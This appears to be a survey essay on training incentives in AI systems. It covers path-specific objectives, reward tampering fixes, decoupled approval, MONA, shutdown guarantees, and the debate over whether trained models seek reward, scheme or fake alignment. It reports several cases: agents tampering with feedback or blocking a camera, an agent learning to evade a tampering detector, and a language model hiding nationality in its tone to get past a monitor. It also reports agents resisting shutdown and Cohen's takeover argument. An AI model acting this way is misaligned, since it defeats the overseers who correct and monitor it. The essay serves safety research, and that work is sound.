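The on-policy label is particularly unhelpful for these systems. According to *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026), large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning is off-policy in practice, because the policy that generates the training data differs from the one being updated. That mismatch doesn't make a model ignore modifications the way Q-learning does.

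In ordinary training, the error on a later word also adjusts the computations a model performs at earlier words. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested the effect of this more directly by blocking the gradients that make these adjustments and comparing the results. On a synthetic task, they found clear evidence that ordinary training makes a model compute things early that only help later. On natural text, the effect was weaker but grew with model size.

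Evolution strategies have become practical for large models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to fine-tune every parameter in models with billions of them, and report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure whether a model behaves well only when a supervisor tests it.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies because its reward depends on the relationship between two separate outputs, a model's answer to a question and its statement about whether it knows the answer. Training on individual examples has difficulty connecting the two, whereas evolution strategies score the model's behaviour as a whole. Scoring behaviour as a whole also let evolution strategies connect good behaviour in simulation with exploitation in reality.

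## Changing the setup to remove an unwanted incentive

The recommender trained on clicks gains 0.2 expected clicks by polarising its users. Its developers could add a penalty for polarisation, but they would have to measure people's opinions and decide which ones to penalise. They could instead change the training objective so that no directed path runs from the posts through the user's opinion to the utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the graph has such a path through that outcome. A recommender that is optimal for the new objective therefore can't polarise users intentionally, although it may still polarise them.

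### Path-specific objectives

A *path-specific objective* leaves out the effects a decision has through a chosen causal path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, build one by choosing a default action and working out what the protected variable would have been after it. They then score every possible action as if the variable had that value. For a decision $d$, a default $\bar{d}$ and a protected variable $Z$, the score is

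$$\mathbb{E}[U_{d,\,Z_{\bar{d}}}]$$

This is the expected utility of choosing $d$ if $Z$ behaved as though the agent had chosen $\bar{d}$.

Suppose that by default the recommender shows apolitical posts, which leave everyone neutral. Neutral users click on political posts with probability 0.4 and on apolitical posts with probability 0.5. Apolitical posts now score higher, so the recommender shows them, but the actual probability of a click falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

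But suppose neutral users clicked on political posts with probability 0.55. Political posts would then score 0.55 against 0.5, so the repaired recommender would still choose them. Everyone would still become polarised, though now only as a side effect of choosing the highest-scoring posts, so removing the incentive to influence something does not guarantee that the system won't influence it.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for variables they call *delicate*, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. The method makes a delicate variable safe only if the variable is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and encounter many different influences. This hypothesis looks weaker for someone who gets most of their news from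 one recommender. Stability is much harder to prove than instability, which a single harmful example can show.

When a task has several steps, an action can also affect the protected variable indirectly, by changing something else first. The objective therefore has to exclude any effect that the agent's actions or the rest of the state have on that variable. The agent can still observe the variable's real value and respond to it.

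In one example, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. The path-specific objective scores each plan as if the person stayed where they are, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

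Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. Its average reward was 1.43. Subtracting a penalty of 11 for each push, which the agent never saw in training, lowered the average to 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

To use the method, developers must estimate how the protected variable would have behaved by default. They can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or hold it at its current value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, because that would restore the path. For effects over more than one step, experiments alone can't determine the correct value, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions.

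Farquhar and colleagues tried all three estimates in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They changed the score that population-based training used to select recommenders so that it no longer counted gains from shifting users' interests. Over 100 runs, users' interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

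Some drift remained under every method, even with random recommendations, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender changes their interests faster because it keeps showing them the same topics.

### Keeping the current reward function

The developers' other recommender has a different unwanted path, from its posts through users' ratings to the reward model that scores later posts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) covers this problem and more direct forms of tampering, such as an agent rewriting the program that calculates its reward.

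One remedy is *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea they trace to work by Schmidhuber in 2007. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function's parameters at step $t$. An ordinary agent choosing an action at step $k$ maximises the left-hand sum below, while the modified agent maximises the right-hand one:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

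The modified recommender would evaluate all future states with the current reward model. It can no longer change that model, and changing later versions would not directly raise its score.

However, a less direct path remains, because tomorrow's reward model will determine tomorrow's posts, and today's model will score the results. An agent that plans for this has a reason to stop anyone from changing its reward function, including developers who want to correct it. To remove this path too, the agent has to plan as if it would keep following its current reward function, even if that function later changes.

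Everitt and colleagues illustrate these agents in a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward for either object by standing on a particular square. They work out what an optimal agent of each kind would do:

| Agent | Optimal behaviour |
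|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Changes the function to reward both objects, then collects both |
| Uses its current function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores later changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

Ignoring later changes to the reward function has drawbacks. The agent may spend several steps moving rocks into the goal area, then have to remove them after the correction. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

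The incentive is absent only if the diagram also lacks certain arrows. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it to appear more cooperative.

Another remedy is to make the utility depend directly on what the user wants and treat the user's feedback only as evidence, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The agent then has no reason to distort the feedback, but it may have reason to seek more of it, perhaps by interrogating the user. Developers must also specify how feedback relates to preferences. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

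Protecting the reward function does not protect its inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. The reward function is unchanged, but it receives a false location. They discuss Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, since a car that had caused the false reading could still predict that it was far from its destination. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

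### Decoupled approval

Sometimes an agent can interfere with the equipment that delivers all its feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer.

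Suppose an agent can do its work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. With ordinary feedback, pressing earns 10 and working earns 1, so the agent learns to press. With decoupled feedback, the scores are:

| Action taken | Score if asked about working | Score if asked about pressing |
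|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press | 11 | 10 |

Working always scores one point more, so the agent learns to work. The button still distorts the scores, but an action no longer affects the feedback used to evaluate it.

The same reasoning gives a proof for policy-gradient training. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the supervisor's true score and $c$ the distortion. The expected update is

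$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

Because $c$ is independent of $k$, and $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ averages zero under the policy, the distortion has no effect on the expected update.

The proof assumes that tampering changes the score of every possible question by the same amount. If the button raised scores only for questions about pressing, the agent could still learn to press. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering break this assumption.

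The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can move the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
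| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agents trained on approval considered only the score for their next action, so they had no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper. This change accounts for most of the improvement, and decoupling reduced tampering further. The last row suggests that about 6% of episodes involve accidental contact with the blocks.

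Penalising detected tampering failed because an agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. The detector had worked well on an agent that was not trained against it.

The drawback of decoupled approval is that the supervisor must judge an action's long-term consequences in advance. In the experiment, this judgement came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would often know much less about where an action would lead.

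### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Language models that work over many steps can set up a reward at one step and collect it at another. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this with *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. They train each action on its immediate reward $r^I$ plus an approval score $r^A$, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later:

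$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\ \big(r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

Later rewards do not affect the training of earlier actions, which removes every path in the diagram from an action through later states to that action's utility. The graph test from *Agent Incentives* shows that the agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. It still has one on the approval score, so it may gain by making an action look better than it is.

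In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thoroughly they covered the task. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were easy to pass, followed by poor code. MONA used the same reward signals and differed only in that the reward for the code could not influence how the model learned to write tests. With MONA, the model received a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Each method was run ten times.

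The model could already solve many of the tasks, so the researchers prompted it to behave like a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. This part of the setup was artificial, and the researchers think it affected what the model explored.

In a second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

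With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. Given two applicants who differed only in nationality, it described the finances of the one it should reject more negatively. The monitor rarely detected this, and average penalties were below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

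This protection disappeared when the approval score depended on outcomes. The researchers had a frozen model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval score, instead of asking a rater to judge the summary. The model being trained again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the approval score had restored the path from the summary through the loan decision to the reward.

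The third experiment used a grid where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and collect a reward for each box it pushes in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while MONA agents did not. With less accurate approval scores, agents needed to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even when the scores were very noisy, some planning horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

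MONA's main drawback is that an agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol. The move at first looked like a mistake to top players, so approval-based training would probably have discouraged it.

The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that returned the expected answer to each test. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. They would also have to avoid choosing among MONA-trained models by their final results, since that selection would again reward plans whose benefits come later.

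### Shutting an agent down

Consider a chatbot whose developers train it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might talk users out of switching it off, or open a new window after they do. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model this kind of problem with the following path:

```
conversation  →  user's instruction  →  agent's response  →  shutdown  →  user's utility
```

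The conversation and the response are the agent's decisions. Let $H=0$ mean that the user asks for a shutdown, and $S=0$ that the agent shuts down, along with any other agents it has created. The user's utility $U$ is measured from a neutral level of 0. Carey and Everitt propose three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the agent always shuts down if asked, so $P(S=0 \mid do(H=0))=1$.
- *Vigilance*: the user asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be worse off if the agent continued.
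- *Caution*: shutting down would not leave the user below the neutral level on average, so $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the user's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant user asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In every other situation, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The user therefore does at least as well on average as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down gives an expected utility of at least 0.

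Suppose the chatbot is worth 1 to 40% of its users and −1 to the other 60%, while shutting down is worth 0. If the harmed users ask for a shutdown and the chatbot obeys, the average value per user is 0.4. If it disobeys, or if those users don't realise it is harming them, the average is −0.2.

Caution covers the less obvious case where the chatbot makes itself so indispensable that every user would lose 2 without it. A vigilant user who is losing 1 by continuing would then have no reason to ask for a shutdown, and the average would again be −0.2.

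Carey and Everitt also prove that a vigilant user with an obedient agent stays in control when their preferences change. As long as the change doesn't make the user less vigilant, they will still do at least as well as they would by shutting the agent down. This guarantee doesn't hold for an agent that manipulates users but correctly guesses when they would want it to shut down. Such an agent might serve their original preferences well but fail someone who just wanted it to follow instructions.

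Several methods remove the agent's incentive to influence the shutdown instruction, but they don't guarantee all three conditions. When someone asks the agent to shut down, *utility indifference* compensates it for the reward it expects to lose. The agent then gains nothing by making the request more or less likely. But before it receives an instruction, it plans as if no shutdown request will come, so it may create other agents that nobody can shut down.

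*Causal indifference* fixes this by having the agent prepare for both a shutdown request and no request, without counting its own influence on which one occurs. This is a path-specific objective that leaves out the effect of the conversation on the instruction. The agent has a reason to remain able to shut down, but no reason to tell users what they need to know to request it. Removing the incentive to mislead users therefore does not ensure vigilance, which requires them to recognise when they need a shutdown.

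Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also falls short, because the agent may ignore an instruction if it starts with mistaken beliefs about the user's preferences or thinks the user is making a mistake.

Carey and Everitt's algorithm chooses the highest-scoring policy that meets all three conditions. This works by definition if such a policy exists. But checking vigilance and caution requires the user's true utility function, and developers who had that function could train the agent to maximise it directly, with much less need for shutdown instructions. Approximations might help, such as having AI advisers debate a plan to inform the user, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. It is not known how close these would come to the guarantee.

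Even if a system obeys shutdown commands, its designers must define what counts as shutting down. Cutting the power may be enough for a chatbot, but it could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network.

### Use in practice

These methods have had little practical testing. Carey describes his 2024 thesis as conceptual and theoretical, with worked examples but no experiments on AI systems. Tests of path-specific objectives used a small grid and a simulated recommender, and tests of decoupled approval used simulated environments. The results on the shutdown conditions are proofs.

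The causal knowledge these methods require is a major obstacle. To use a path-specific objective on a real recommender, developers would have to decide which parts of a user's psychology to protect, at least partly observe them, and predict how they would have changed if the user had seen different posts. A mistake can restore the path without anyone noticing. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that this can happen if the developers score posts with a click predictor trained on users whom earlier posts had influenced.

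MONA applied the analysis to language models in 2025. It requires less knowledge of the environment because developers control the path it removes, so they can stop later rewards from affecting earlier actions without knowing how those actions change the world. The overseer still needs to understand the actions' likely consequences to give useful approval scores. Hahm and colleagues also used causal influence diagrams with language models that year, but their safety prompts don't change the incentives in training.

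The MONA team did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. They thought those systems could do too little harm to justify the loss in performance, and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They also warned against using a monitor's score as a reward in ordinary multi-step training unless developers could tolerate a model learning to hide its reasoning, as theirs had done with the loan applications.

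## Whether the training objective becomes the system's goal

Path-specific objectives, MONA and the other repairs change the training objective. This changes what a system tries to do only if training gives it that objective as its goal, or a goal that leads to the same choices. Formal work often assumes that training does this. In the model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, designers can't write down their true preferences, so they supply a proxy reward, which the agent optimises. Everitt and colleagues similarly ask when a reinforcement learning agent has an "instrumental goal" to tamper with its reward.

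Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for doing its task and 10 for pressing a switch that overrides its reward. The optimal policy is to press the switch. If the agent pressed the switch but it stayed off, as it would have if the agent had done the task instead, the reward would fall from 10 to 0, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the switch. Researchers disagree about whether a trained agent would press it, and about what the agent would want if it did.

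### Why an advanced agent might seek reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with the process that delivers its reward. Cohen explains their central thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. Developers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as a reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

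The agent's reward might depend on the number on the box or on the number in the camera's image, and both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The agent could find out which is right by holding a card that reads "1" in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, the best long-term plan is to take control of the camera and stop anyone from interfering.

Cohen restates the argument's six assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022):

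1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large bias towards the hypothesis its developers intended.
4. An experiment to tell the two hypotheses apart costs little, whichever is true.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
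6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

The first four lead the agent to run the experiment. The last two imply that it can seize control of its reward and overcome people who resist. Cohen concludes that such an agent, planning over the long term, would cause everyone to die.

Cohen accepts that the argument would not apply to some agents. One that has only ever seen chess boards would probably favour the hypothesis that winning games produces reward, because the alternative requires it to imagine the Earth, a computer on it, and a memory cell that records the result. An agent with a short planning horizon might decide against the experiment because it would take up much of the time the agent cares about. But Cohen expects most useful agents to model the real world and plan further ahead. Using figures he deliberately biased towards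 optimism, he gives only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent whose developers had not tried to avoid the argument's assumptions would still violate at least one of them.

These assumptions describe what the agent can work out and do. The argument also depends on the agent trying to maximise reward, a claim Cohen defends separately.

### What a policy-gradient update reinforces

Alex Turner rejects that premise in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He argues that policy gradient training doesn't generally produce such agents, because of how the update works.

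Let $\pi_\theta(a)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ chooses action $a$, and let $R(a)$ be the reward for that action. Expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)$$

To increase it, we need its gradient. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta(a) = \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)$, we can write the gradient as an average over the policy's own actions:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]$$

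REINFORCE estimates this average from the actions the agent takes. After each one, it makes the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Reward enters only as a multiplier on an action that the agent has already taken. Until the agent presses the switch, no update contains the information that pressing it pays 10.

Suppose the policy has a single parameter and presses the switch with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which starts at one in a million. The two possible updates are:

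| Action | Reward | Change in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Press the switch | 10 | $+10\alpha(1-p)$ |
| Do the task | 1 | $-\alpha p$ |

The average change per episode is $9\alpha p(1-p)$, which is positive, so on average the updates favour the switch. But that average depends on an event that happens once in a million episodes. Over 10,000 episodes, the chance that the agent ever presses the switch is

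$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

In the other 99% of training runs, the agent does its task every time and becomes very slightly less likely to press the switch.

A single press would not change much either. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would raise the probability of pressing the switch from one in a million to about 2.7 in a million. The policy would eventually learn to press it more often than not, but this would take nearly two million episodes on average.

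Turner makes the same point about the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, which typically require the agent to keep trying every action. A real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. He gives the example of a person who has never tried cocaine. However rewarding the drug would be, their brain's learning process doesn't force them to travel across the world to try it.

What training reinforces depends on what the agent was doing when it got the reward. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The training updates strengthen the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and put it in the bin. If the robot later learns how the button works, it has no particular reason to want to press it, and may have a reason not to. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish could foresee that rewarding itself for pressing the button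 would change what it cares about, and that it would then clear less rubbish.

But that robot might still want control of the button. Quintin Pope, whose discussions with Turner led to the essay, suggests in a footnote that an AI would probably seize the button to stop people from changing its values. Cohen and Turner could therefore both expect an AI to interfere with the reward process but disagree about why.

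Turner has since narrowed his claims. The original essay said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general statement and wrote that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The original wording was too strong because, in the formula, the gradient strengthens any weights that would have made the action more likely, whether or not they produced it. In September 2023 he added that the essay was about *model-free* policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without having it predict the results of its actions.

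Turner disputes the common argument that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects them for high reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their main aim. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its environment, training selects equally for seeking reward, the goal and red objects.

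### Planners and pretrained models

The exploration argument does not apply to an agent that can predict what the switch does. A *model-based* agent predicts the results of possible actions before it chooses one. If it knows that the switch gives a reward of 10 and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, it will press the switch in its first episode.

The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its reward, but doubts that real systems become more like AIXI as they improve. Another reason for caution, from *Embedded Agency* (2019), is that AIXI is uncomputable and, unlike a real agent, stands outside the environment it acts on.

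Whether a practical planner presses the switch depends on how it scores its plans. If it uses a reward predictor trained only on episodes of ordinary work, the predictor may not assign pressing the switch a high value. If it scores plans by completed tasks and knows what the switch does, it has a reason to leave the switch alone. Only a planner that understands the switch and ranks plans by predicted reward will press it straight away.

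Pretrained language models weaken Turner's argument in another way, because they may try unusual actions much more often than a randomly initialised policy. Suppose such a model presses the switch once in 100 episodes at first. Training reinforces each press, which makes the next one more likely. With the same learning rate as before, the model would press the switch in more than half of episodes after about six presses, which would typically take a few hundred episodes.

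That makes the behaviour likely but does not show what the model's goal is. The model may have learned to press that particular switch without learning to look for other ways of increasing its reward.

Cohen argues that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must treat reward as evidence of what counts as success, experiment to find out what produces reward, and then do more of that. Once an agent has learned this strategy, Cohen expects it to try the strategy elsewhere and find that it works there too. In a Twitter discussion, his opponents replied that a person would start with expectations about what success in a game looks like and adjust them. Cohen considers this the same strategy in different words.

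The example is good evidence that a very general agent would model where its reward comes from. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent would choose reward or success if it could not have both, because in these games they coincide. An agent that wanted to win and used reward to learn how would play just as well as one that wanted the reward itself.

The two sides also draw different lessons from human behaviour. Turner thinks that people learn values such as caring about dogs through a process like reinforcement learning, and that those values make them unwilling to give up everything else for pleasure. Cohen objects that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because they have innate drives, such as attraction to others before any romantic experience. He argues that people's lack of interest in maximising reward is therefore weak evidence about an agent whose goals come only from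 reward. In a comment on *AI X-risk >35%*, one reader describes a monk who realises that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but declines them because they would change his goals. The monk satisfies Cohen's first assumption, because he can form the hypothesis, but he doesn't act on it. Cohen could reply that the monk's reluctance may be partly innate.

### Reward optimisation and specification gaming

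People often use "reward hacking" for two different behaviours. In *reward optimisation*, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. It might overwrite its reward function, or search for whatever output its reward model scores highest. In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended way to score well on a task, for example by writing code that returns the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. A model could learn to do this because training reinforced it, without any aim that involves reward.

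Turner says that his 2022 essay was about reward optimisation and that nearly all the reward hacking seen in recent language models is specification gaming, so he does not count it as evidence against his view. He thinks his view is supported by Anthropic's finding that a model very rarely rewrote its reward function, even after training that encouraged it to exploit simpler flaws.

He nevertheless considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons:

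- Language models read many descriptions of AI systems that seek reward. A model that comes to see itself as a smart AI may then behave as those descriptions predict.
- Language models have turned out to be easier to steer than he expected, so developers could probably make one prioritise reward by telling it to or by training it to.
- Language models already understand what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. Any reasoning they do about reward is there for training to strengthen.

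The third reason undermines an argument he used to make. He had thought that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent started seeking it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. This may be true of a robot that learns from scratch, but not of a pretrained language model.

The first reason is similar to the *persona selection model* that Anthropic published in 2026, which describes a language model as an actor or author that can simulate a huge range of characters, including the assistant that users talk to. In this view, what a system pursues depends partly on which character training brings out. Training could bring out a character that seeks reward, or one that wants to be helpful and sometimes cuts corners.

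Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser, and he has set out what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show that a system trained by reinforcement learning:

1. chooses more reward without task completion over task completion without more reward, in over 70% of cases across varied tasks;
2. acquired this behaviour through standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it to maximise reward;
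3. tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns the reward.

Calling the behaviour spontaneous requires further evidence. The behaviour could reappear in a model that had never read about AI, it could persist after researchers reliably removed stereotypes of misbehaving AI, or a credible analysis could show that reinforcement learning alone had produced it.

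A model that always gave the answer it thought the grader would score highest, whether or not the answer was right, would fail the third condition if it never interfered with the grader. But Turner defines reward optimisation as choosing actions because they bring reward, so this model would still be optimising for reward. A negative result on this test would therefore not rule out systems that seek reward through their ordinary outputs.

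### Optimisers with their own objectives

Training searches for a policy that does well on the training objective. Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered another possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), that this policy might itself be an optimiser, which searches for plans that do well on some objective of its own. They call such a system a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. In the evolution analogy, people are the mesa-optimisers.

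Training evaluates the policy's behaviour without checking the mesa-objective directly, so any objective that produces good behaviour in training can survive, even if it produces different behaviour in new situations. In the switch example, a learned optimiser that wanted to complete tasks would leave the switch alone, however well it understood the consequences of pressing it, while one that wanted a high reward would press it. If the switch was missing during training, both would behave the same way, so training would not favour either.

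Hubinger and colleagues also describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a system whose objective differs from the training objective performs well in training to avoid having its own objective changed. *Embedded Agency* discusses the wider problem that when any optimiser creates other optimisers, their goals may not match its own.

Hubinger and colleagues agree with Turner that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming its goal, but they describe the result of training differently. They are concerned with systems that have an internal objective and search for ways to achieve it, while Turner expects a set of tendencies that different situations activate. He also thinks it is usually a mistake to treat reward as a statement of a goal.

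### Patterns that cause their own selection

Alex Mallen, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a way to compare these possibilities in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). He models a system's behaviour as the result of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that influence its actions. Training increases the influence of some patterns and reduces that of others, so we should expect to find patterns that gained influence through the actions they produced during training.

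His example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. The main causal links are:

```
actions                           →  tests passed, reward-model score
tests passed, reward-model score  →  reward
reward                            →  pattern's influence in deployment
pattern's influence               →  long-run power
```

Mallen's graph resembles a causal influence diagram, except that it treats a pattern's influence in deployment as the quantity to maximise. He identifies three kinds of motivation that would do this equally well:

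| Motivation | What it seeks | Expected behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Influence in deployment, or a close cause of it such as reward | Probably continues to do whatever gets selected |
| Schemer | Something that influence would help to bring about, such as a long-term goal | Tries to gain lasting power |
| Kludge | A mixture of proxies, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Depends on the mixture, and may resemble behaviour in training |

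Training does not always strengthen a motivation that is closely related to reward. Suppose an agent is motivated to get a high number in the log file that records rewards. If passing tests is the best way to get one, training will strengthen this motivation. If the agent can edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, editing it will not lead training to strengthen the motivation.

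The behaviour developers want is often less fit than any of the three. If a test is wrong, a system that follows the developers' intentions will fail it and earn less reward than a system that does whatever passes the test.

Since all three kinds can behave identically in training, we can't tell from the graph which to expect. Mallen therefore considers *implicit priors*, his term for everything other than behaviour that affects which patterns training finds. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that works in every situation, which may take less of the network's capacity to represent than a long list of proxies. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, so training might be likely to find one of them. One commenter objects that we can't conclude anything from the number of goals without evidence about which ones neural networks tend to learn. One reason to doubt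 that training produces schemers is that a schemer has to reason that reward will help with its long-term goal. If that reasoning never changes what the system does in training, it may fade and leave a system that simply wants reward.

Mallen distinguished several types of fitness-seeker in January 2026, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. When an agent takes several steps, a basic policy-gradient update reinforces the action at step $t$ in proportion to its *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards from then on:

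$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

A system might want reward for the whole episode, or a high return for its current action alone. Both goals lead to the same choices if the system gets a single reward at the end and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1. The choices can differ under MONA, which gives each action its own approval score and so favours systems that care only about the current action. Such systems may be less dangerous, since a single action gives them little opportunity to take control. A third type of system wants influence in deployment and would give up reward to get it.

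Mallen doesn't expect real systems to be perfectly fit. He notes that many current models probably finish training without learning some reward hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. The same thing happens in 99% of runs in the switch example. The order of events can also matter, since a model penalised for a crude hack early on may never try a subtler version that would have gone unnoticed.

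Developers also test models after training and change the training if they dislike the results. This selects against systems that openly seek reward, but it can favour schemers and influence-seekers, which have a reason to pass the tests.

Mallen considers the lack of reflection one of the model's most important gaps. A system that thinks about its own motivations may change them, and he says this could be the main cause of what AI systems want. In *Fitness-Seekers* he suggests that wanting reward is unlikely to survive much reflection, partly because the concept of reward applies poorly to situations far from training. If a system also has even a weak long-term goal, that goal may prevail, since a system that cares only about its current reward has little reason to preserve that preference.

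### What each view leaves of incentive analysis

If Cohen and his co-authors are right, an advanced planner with an incentive to control its reward will probably try to do so, and removing that incentive would be very valuable. But Cohen thinks that current-reward-function optimisation would still give the agent a reason to control the function's inputs, perhaps by creating other agents to do it. He considers Everitt and colleagues' remedies for this unworkable in the real world, because they require the agent to know its environment in advance.

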